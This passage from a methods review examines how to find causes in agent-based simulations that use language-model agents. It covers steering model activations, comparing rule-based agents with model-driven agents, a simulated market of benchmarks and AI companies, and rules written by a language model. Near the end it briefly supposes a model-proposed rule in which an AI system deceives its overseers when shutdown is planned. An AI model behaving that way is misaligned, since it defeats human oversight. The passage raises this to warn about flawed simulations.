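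A reader with only the transcripts could not have told these cases apart. In each case, finding the cause took a second set of runs with something changed. Stated reasons are therefore useful as leads. If a simulated lab keeps mentioning its investors when it cuts safety, the modeller should rerun the simulation without investors. Investors could still be the cause even if the lab never mentions them.

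### Varying the suspected causes

In *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024), the researcher or a language model names the possible causes before any simulation runs. A program then creates agents that differ only in those respects. In one example, two GPT-4 agents bargain over a mug. The program varied the buyer's budget (nine values), the seller's minimum price (nine values) and the seller's attachment to the mug (five values), and ran one conversation for each of the 405 combinations.

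Half of the conversations ended in a deal. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points. Each extra dollar in the seller's minimum lowered it by 3.5 points, and each step up in attachment lowered it by 2.5. The program set the three causes independently of each other, so none of these effects can be a side effect of another.

Looking for causes after the run is much riskier. Manning and colleagues used the same data to study what made conversations longer. The buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both had significant effects, but these shrank and lost significance when they added whether a deal happened as another possible cause, as an analyst might reasonably do. These two limits partly determine whether there is a deal, so holding the deal constant hides their influence. Someone reading a lab simulation's transcripts can also mistake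 a gloomy strategy memo for the cause of a safety cut when both follow from bad news about a rival.

Manning and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results without running the simulations. Across four scenarios, it predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects correctly, but its estimates were on average 13.2 times too large. In a simulated art auction, its forecasts of the final price had a typical error of about $93. Standard auction theory, which predicts a price close to the second-highest bidder's limit, was off by about $11. The agents had therefore behaved much as the theory predicts, even though the model could not apply it when asked for a forecast. This is some evidence against simple recall and another reason not to rely on a model's own account of what drives its behaviour. GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models may forecast better.

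This kind of design is open to a serious objection, even when only one number in the prompt changes. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. As prices rose, about 1,000 Americans who answered similar questions bought less, but the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less, even when the price of zero was left out.

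This probably happened because changing the price also changed what the model assumed about things the prompt had not mentioned. When the researchers asked the model to fill in what the shopper had paid last time and the price of a competing product, it gave higher figures if the current price was higher. The inference is sensible, since these prices do tend to rise together in a real shop, but it means the experiment was no longer changing one thing at a time.

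A simulated lab has the same problem. Widening the gap from one point to three may also imply that the lagging lab has weaker staff and impatient investors. Specifying the staff and investors in the prompt would help, but Gui and Toubia warn that anything a prompt mentions gets more attention than it would in real life. They recommend revealing the experiment's design to the model, which improved the results for every model they tested.

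That advice contradicts *The PIMMUR Principles*, which says agents should know nothing about the design. The two probably suit different tasks. Revealing the design makes sense when a researcher wants to forecast how shoppers would respond. It makes less sense in an agent-based model, because a lab that knows its rival's lead is an experimental setting is no longer in the situation the researcher wants to study. As a compromise, the researcher can give the gap an accidental cause within the story, such as a fire that delayed the lab's last training run. The model then has less reason to infer that the lab is badly managed, though a fire may carry other associations.

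### Reading and steering internal states

A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a word. Fan and colleagues looked for the causes of an agent's choices in these activations, using Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. In their main test, 40 agents chose between 50 tokens of play money for certain and a 50% chance of a prize that ranged from 10 to 180 tokens. The two options are worth the same on average when the prize is 100 tokens. The agents were somewhat cautious and switched to the gamble only when the prize reached around 125.

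The researchers used a sparse autoencoder and a probe. The sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the model's activations into thousands of features, each with a short description written by another language model. The probe is a simple formula trained to predict from the activations whether an agent would choose the safe or the risky option. Researchers can also use either tool to steer the model, by strengthening a feature or by pushing the activations in the direction the probe has found. The model then continues from the altered activations.

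Prompts gave only crude control over risk-taking. Telling agents to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made them gamble for prizes as low as 20 to 25 tokens. Strengthening two features related to risk changed the smallest prize they would gamble for more gradually, bringing it to about 75 tokens at a moderate setting. The probe could set this threshold almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

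Steering did not always work better than prompting. In the ultimatum game, where an agent accepts or rejects a share of 100 tokens, prompts with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning also produced graded changes in behaviour. In a task that involved listing uses for a brick, asking the model to reason step by step raised its creativity score by about 1.5 points, while strengthening creativity features lowered it by 0.2.

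A researcher may be able to change an agent's choice through a feature that doesn't normally cause it, just as pushing a car moves it even though its engine normally does. To show that a feature explains the agents' caution, a researcher would have to weaken that feature and see whether the caution disappears. The probe's training labels were also the agents' own choices, so it may have found the model's upcoming answer rather than an attitude to risk. One way to check is to test the same direction on a different problem. Fan and colleagues report such a check for creativity, where a probe trained on bricks also worked for staplers, paperclips and bowls.

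The descriptions of the features need caution too. The most active features in the lottery included one for decisions based on probability, as expected, but also one for explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request. The brick task activated a feature for the Russian word for brick. These odd descriptions could be clues to an unexpected mechanism or merely bad labels.

Fan and colleagues tested single agents, so nobody yet knows how well the method explains outcomes that arise from interaction. Steering too hard also makes the model produce nonsense, and strengthening one feature can disturb others. Still, these tools could address a problem that editing the prompt cannot. If a probe could detect when an agent recognises a famous experiment, a modeller might weaken that signal without changing the prompt and see whether the published result disappears. For now, outside researchers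 can try this only on models with public weights, because companies do not give customers access to the activations of closed models.

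## Running the same simulation with both kinds of agent

A simulation with language-model agents and an older rule-based study usually differ in their networks, payoffs and measures as well as their agents, so the agents may not be the reason their results differ. The most direct way to find out what replacing the agents changes is to run the same simulated world with both kinds. Any difference larger than chance then comes from the replacement.

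Replacing a rule with a language model changes more than how the agents decide, because the model also needs a prompt, a memory and a way of turning its answers into numbers. The result of the comparison also depends on which rule the modeller picks. To compare the language models with a range of rules, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* samples many rules, gives every agent in a run the same one, and starts these runs from the same resources as the language-model runs.

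In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model to one of roughly 320 residents in a Schelling model. The language model only counted the resident's neighbours of its own kind, and ordinary code did everything else. Some small models miscounted or failed to return usable answers. With a larger model, the share of satisfied residents followed the same course as in the fully rule-based version, though the simulation ran far more slowly. This is some evidence that the connection between the code and the model works, but one resident is only 0.3% of the population, so even a model that always miscounted would hardly have changed that share.

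Zhang and colleagues compare rule-based agents with agents driven by three language models in Schelling's model and in Sugarscape, where wealth becomes unequal as agents forage. They examine how each simulation develops as well as its final pattern, because two versions can reach similar results in very different ways.

### Hidden benchmark questions

The most relevant example for AI governance is a simulation by Dave and colleagues in which companies, a regulator and funders can plan either by written rules or with a language model. They used it to study what happens when the organisation behind a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, keeps the questions secret. Secrecy might make scores a better guide to what customers get, because companies can't prepare as precisely for hidden questions.

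Each simulated company has a level for each of six capabilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these levels, plus noise. Customer satisfaction is another weighted average, with weights based on customers' needs. The outcome of interest is the gap between score and satisfaction. When a benchmark goes private, its weights change somewhat, on the assumption that hidden questions test a slightly different mix of skills from public ones. The simulation also publishes its scores only every three months.

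The study compares five conditions, including one with only public benchmarks and one with only private ones. Each condition has 50 runs with rule-based agents, 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3 with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 with GPT-5.5.

Switching from all-public to all-private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks in the Sonnet runs and on 9 of 13 in the rule-based runs. The direction of change was the same in both versions for 12 benchmarks, and on the thirteenth both changes were close to zero. The gap widened for Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning in all ten Sonnet runs and in at least 96% of the rule-based runs. The ranking of the conditions was the same in the few runs with the other two models.

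### What the agreement shows

Coin flips would match on at least 12 of 13 benchmarks only about once in 585 tries. But that is the wrong comparison, because the two versions share the code that computes the scores. Satisfaction doesn't depend on a benchmark's weights, so for each benchmark

change in gap ≈ Σ capability × (hidden weight − public weight),

where the sum runs over the six capabilities. Clinical Reasoning mostly measures knowledge, but its hidden questions give more credit for reasoning, in which the simulated companies are stronger. Suppose a company has a level of 0.5 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning, and the hidden questions shift 0.1 of the weight from the first to the second. The score rises by 0.02 no matter who planned the company's budget.

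Planners can affect the result only by changing the capabilities. Dave and colleagues measured this in the rule-based runs by scoring the final capabilities under both sets of weights. The new weights accounted for 93–96% of the effect, and changes in capability had no clear influence on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. There is no such breakdown for the language-model runs. However, the Opus companies put 20–24% of their budgets into safety, compared with 26–30% for Sonnet and 26–32% for GPT-5.5, and the main result still held, so it seems to depend very little on how companies plan.

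The two-lab model contains an extreme case of this. If a language model replaces the lagging lab's rule and the lab still catches up, its net safety cuts will add up to exactly 1, as they did under the rule, however the language model plans them. That match would follow from the arithmetic, so it would not be evidence about how labs behave.

The language-model companies know which benchmarks are private, and those running on Claude models mentioned hidden questions or delayed scores in about 32% of their planning entries. The rule-based companies cannot use this information, yet they produced nearly the same pattern, so knowing which benchmarks are private cannot be necessary for it.

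Planning may also matter a little more than the 93–96% suggests. The formula gives the wrong direction for three benchmarks if it uses the companies' starting capabilities, so the pattern depends on how they invest during the run. But the two versions also share much of the code for that process, including a formula that updates companies' beliefs about what benchmarks reward and a fixed setting for how far research follows benchmarks rather than customers.

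A third set of runs, in which companies choose their budgets at random, would be an easy way to settle this. If random planners also matched on 12 benchmarks, the agreement would be no evidence that either kind of planner is sensible.

### A possible disagreement

A different experiment tests planning better because its outcome depends more on companies' choices. Dave and colleagues let the benchmark organisation sell extra test attempts and early access to new benchmarks. They measured market concentration as the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and about 0.17 for six equal companies. Selling access raised concentration by 0.041 in 30 pairs of rule-based runs. In the two pairs of language-model runs, it lowered concentration by 0.019 and 0.039.

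If this difference is real, a regulator could draw opposite conclusions from the two versions. But the rule-based effect has a *p*-value of about 0.20, and two pairs are far too few to establish the language-model effect. In three ordinary Sonnet runs, concentration was 0.29, 0.41 and 0.53, so changes of this size could easily be chance. The versions also limit buying attempts differently. Rule-based companies can spend up to 15% of their basic revenue plus an allowance, while language-model companies choose any number of attempts up to ten. The results could therefore disagree even if both kinds of planner had the same aims. Dave and colleagues treat the reversal as only suggestive.

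Further runs would be affordable. A Sonnet run takes about 63 minutes and costs an estimated $1 to $2, roughly a thousand times as much as a rule-based run. Judging from the spread that the rule-based *p*-value implies, about 100 pairs of runs in each version should be enough to detect a difference this large. The 200 Sonnet runs would cost $200 to $400.

In other tests with the language-model version, removing safety incidents increased the leading company's final market share in all four runs, from 59–74% to 78–82%. The effects of removing the regulator, the media, the funders or the open-source company were small or changed direction, sometimes between repeats with the same seed.

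In another test, an open-source company suddenly drew nearly level with the leader, and every language-model agent read a news story about it. In the first run, four of its five rivals then raised research spending by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three reruns, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4. The agents repeated the story's framing in all four runs, so their written reasoning was far more consistent than their budgets.

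Dave and colleagues kept words such as "gaming" out of the prompts to avoid revealing what the study was about. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the results would hold if the prompts were worded differently. The rule-based version has no prompts, so its agreement on the main result is evidence that this result doesn't depend on wording. The comparison can't provide that evidence for market concentration, where the two versions may disagree.

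### One river, several kinds of farmer

Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, simulated nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, for 100 years. Each year, every household decides how many fields to irrigate. Upstream households take water first, and what is left flows into a lake where households can fish. The equations for the river, crops and fish stayed the same while the method of deciding changed:

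- *Written rules.* After a poor harvest, a farmer adds a field if savings allow, and otherwise irrigates as many as the household can afford. After a better one, the farmer irrigates as many fields as the expected water can supply.
- *Language-model agents.* The model receives the expected water, past harvest and costs, and chooses the number of fields.
- *A game built by a language model.* The model turns the situation into a simple game between neighbours, with "high" and "low" irrigation, and then plays it.
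- *A game refined by an expert.* A researcher writes detailed payoffs, and a program finds an equilibrium, in which no farmer can gain by changing only their own choice.

The researchers tracked each household's accumulated budget and whether it farmed, fished, did both or did neither. The rule-based community survived, but with large inequalities. With language-model agents, upstream households grew richer while others fell into debt. In the game built by the language model, downstream debts were often worse, because farmers kept paying to irrigate fields as their money ran out. The model never treated "low" irrigation as zero fields.

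Shi and colleagues' description of the patterns as strikingly different applies mainly to the games. Rule-based and language-model agents produced a "somewhat similar" mix of farming and fishing, although household budgets differed. A researcher who measured only that mix might have concluded that replacing the rules with a language model made little difference.

Each version where a language model chose the fields also used a persona in the prompt, meant to make farmers less selfish. The expert's game used a tax instead, which rose with the number of fields that neighbours planned to irrigate. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1 agents and for the expert's game.

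| Version | Setting | Poorest household, year 100 | Richest household, year 100 | Both farming and fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | Self-interested | −7,133 | 2,850 | 0% |
| Language-model agents | Balanced | −2,792 | 1,722 | 6.7% |
| Language-model agents | Altruistic | −1,204 | 1,638 | 6.0% |
| Expert's game | No tax | −246 | 3,310 | 6.3% |
| Expert's game | Tax of 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100% |
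| Expert's game | Tax of 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 | 100% |

Only the tax sustained both farming and fishing as intended. The personas reduced the worst debts with DeepSeek-R1, but not reliably with other models. With QwQ-32B agents, the poorest household was deeper in debt under the balanced persona (−1,504) than under the self-interested one (−1,215), although Shi and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across models. No persona raised the share of households that both farmed and fished above about 10%.

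Comparing the persona with the tax puts the language models at a disadvantage, because the study didn't apply the tax to their farmers. The tax changes the payoffs, which the program has to respond to, while a persona only encourages generosity. Applying the same tax in every version would be a better test. The published figures also don't show the spread between repeated runs. And since the study doesn't compare the households' choices with those of real farmers, it can't establish which version is the most realistic, or whether a tax that works on an equilibrium solver would also work on people.

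### Ants and birds with a known answer

Most simulations of AI companies have no correct behaviour to compare with. *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum, 2025) rebuilds two simulations that do, with GPT-4o making the decisions. Both are well-known models from NetLogo, a popular program for agent-based models, one of foraging ants and the other of flocking birds.

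In the original ant model, ants follow scent trails to food and carry it home. After 1,000 steps, colonies of ten rule-based ants and ten GPT-4o ants had each collected about 85 units on average. The standard deviation was about 20 for the rule-based colonies and 7 for the GPT-4o ones. Five runs of each are too few to rule out a difference in the averages of up to about 24 units either way.

The match is less impressive given how the researchers reached it. Their first prompt described the task in general terms, and the ants' foraging was disorganised. Over nine versions, they added instructions such as to use the nest's scent only when carrying food, and to move away from the nest and turn at random when there was no trail. They also replaced the scent readings with the direction of the strongest scent, so that ordinary code made the comparison, and let the code choose a direction when an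 ant answered "random". The final prompt was close to the original rule written in English. Zeng and colleagues warn that such prompts turn the simulation back into a rule-based model.

Colonies split evenly between the two kinds of ant collected about 95 units. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that rules and language models complement each other, but recommend investigating further. With five runs and this much spread, the extra ten units could be due to chance.

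The bird prompt was less detailed. It named three principles of flocking and left GPT-4o to apply them, though it still took five versions to get good results. GPT-4o controlled five of the 30 birds. The flocks looked right, but those five stayed near the edge and collided less often. They averaged 6.3 close neighbours flying in a similar direction, compared with 9.2 for the rule-based birds around them and 11.4 for birds in an entirely rule-based flock. A match in the overall pattern can therefore hide differences that would matter when modelling, say, how a disease spreads through a flock.

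The researchers could correct the prompts because they knew how the ants and birds in these models should behave. Someone who tunes a simulated AI lab until it looks right can only match it to their own expectations.

### Agreement, disagreement and shared error

If both kinds of agent produce the same result, this supports internal validity, provided the results could have differed and nobody tuned one version to match the other. This is because a quirk of the prompt is unlikely to have the same effect as a quirk of the rule. Agreement doesn't establish external validity, since both versions can misrepresent the world.

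Agreement between the two versions of the simulation is stronger evidence if their errors are independent than if they make the same errors. Suppose each version has a 70% chance of getting the direction of an effect right. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree.

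The two versions are likely to share errors, because they run in the same world and often draw on the same theories. In the benchmark study, the researchers chose the benchmarks' weights by judgement, and every score depends on those weights. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the starting set, the gap for Clinical and Legal Reasoning no longer widened in any rule-based run. When they measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. Swapping the planners can't reveal this kind of dependence, so the modeller has to change the simulated world or compare it with outside data.

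If the two versions of a simulation give different results, the choice of agent matters, but the difference doesn't show which version is right. Before interpreting it, the modeller should check that both kinds of agent had the same information and options, which wasn't quite the case in the market-concentration experiment. If the results still differ once these match, and the agents represent people or institutions, at least one version is wrong about them, and only evidence about the real decision-makers can show which. If the language model is itself the subject of the study, the difference may be the main finding.

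### Using the language model for fewer decisions

A modeller can combine both kinds of agent in a hybrid simulation. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, language models make at most 11 planning decisions a month, for six companies, four funders and a regulator. Giving each of the 51 consumer segments its own call would raise the maximum to 62. Making fewer calls reduces the cost and leaves fewer places where a replay can diverge. Written rules also prevent some errors, such as a language model miscalculating a market share, because ordinary code does the calculation.

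A hybrid also makes causes easier to trace, but only as far back as a language model's decision. A modeller can follow exactly how a budget cut led to an incident and then to a loss of customers, but not why the company made the cut. The decisions left to the language model are also still sensitive to wording and still draw on behaviour from stories. These are usually the strategic decisions, where modellers most want realism.

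The rules also limit how much realism the language model can add. For example, simulated companies that can only choose between "more" and "less" spending in three areas can't poach a rival's engineers. A simulation that gives the model little influence produces results close to those of a rule-based one but costs more to run, while giving the model a lot of influence brings back most of the original problems. Modellers can measure this influence by keeping the simulated world's random draws fixed, changing only the model's decisions, and seeing how much the outcome changes.

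Another kind of hybrid uses language models for some of the population and rules for the rest. In a simulation of a network like Twitter, Zhang and colleagues use language models for the core users and rules for ordinary ones. This puts the expensive agents where each has the most influence, but it also means that any quirk of the model can affect many other users. Even the five GPT-4o birds, which had no special position in the flock, may have changed how the rule-based birds flew.

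### Letting the language model write the rules

In Tang and Törnberg's XABM system (*Beyond Black-Box Agents*, 2026), a researcher describes the problem and a language model generates the variables, decision rules and code. The researcher inspects and corrects these, and the simulation then runs without any calls to a language model.

They first tested the system on Schelling's model, for which the language model proposed a new rule:

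signal = α × (share of neighbours of the same kind) + (1 − α) × (share of surrounding cells that are empty).

A resident moves if the signal is below its preference for living among its own kind. The simulation produced segregated clusters much like Schelling's. Tang and Törnberg say the empty-cell term makes a hidden assumption explicit without changing the core mechanism.

That description is too generous, because the new rule can drive residents out of areas where their own kind is already a two-thirds majority. If α and the preference are both 0.5, and a resident has two empty cells and six neighbours around it, four of them of its own kind, the signal is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.46, so the resident moves. Under the original rule it would stay, because at least half its neighbours are of its own kind. Anyone can discover this from one line of code, and setting α to 1 removes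 the extra term. If a language-model agent had the same preference for empty cells, a modeller might never notice it.

Schelling's model is so well known that the language model may have reproduced it from its training data, as Tang and Törnberg acknowledge. They therefore ran a second test on the spiral of silence, the theory that people keep quiet when they believe they are in the minority. The generated rules made about 80% of the human minority fall silent, and boosting the visibility of minority views reduced the difference between the groups. But this theory dates from 1974, so it may also have been in the training data, and the researchers had already written in their description that people in a perceived minority are less likely to speak. The test therefore shows that the system can turn a theory into working code, but it is weak evidence that the system can discover a mechanism.

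Once a simulation is finished, this approach removes several of the problems with language-model agents. Runs are fast and cheap, and can be repeated exactly with the same seed. They are also unaffected if a company retires the model that wrote the rules. As with any rule-based model, a modeller can remove a suspected cause and rerun the simulation. Outside researchers need the code to benefit from this. Tang and Törnberg currently keep theirs in a private repository, which they offer to share on reasonable request.

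Prompt sensitivity remains, however, because a differently worded description might produce a different rule. Borrowed behaviour can also enter at this stage. A language model asked how an AI system responds to a planned shutdown might propose a rule that the system deceives its overseers, because that is what happens in stories. A reviewer could see the rule and still approve it because it sounds plausible. A partial remedy is to request rules from several models, using several descriptions, and run the simulation with every reasonable proposal. This shows whether the conclusion depends on one model's suggestion, and it is practical because the runs take very little compute.

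Inspecting a rule can't show that it is true, either. A language model that suggests the lagging lab should cut safety by a tenth of the gap has no more data on real labs' budgets than a modeller who guesses the same number. Agents that follow written rules also have the usual limits of rule-based agents. To find out how a language model itself behaves, researchers have to observe it rather than rely on rules it wrote for other agents.
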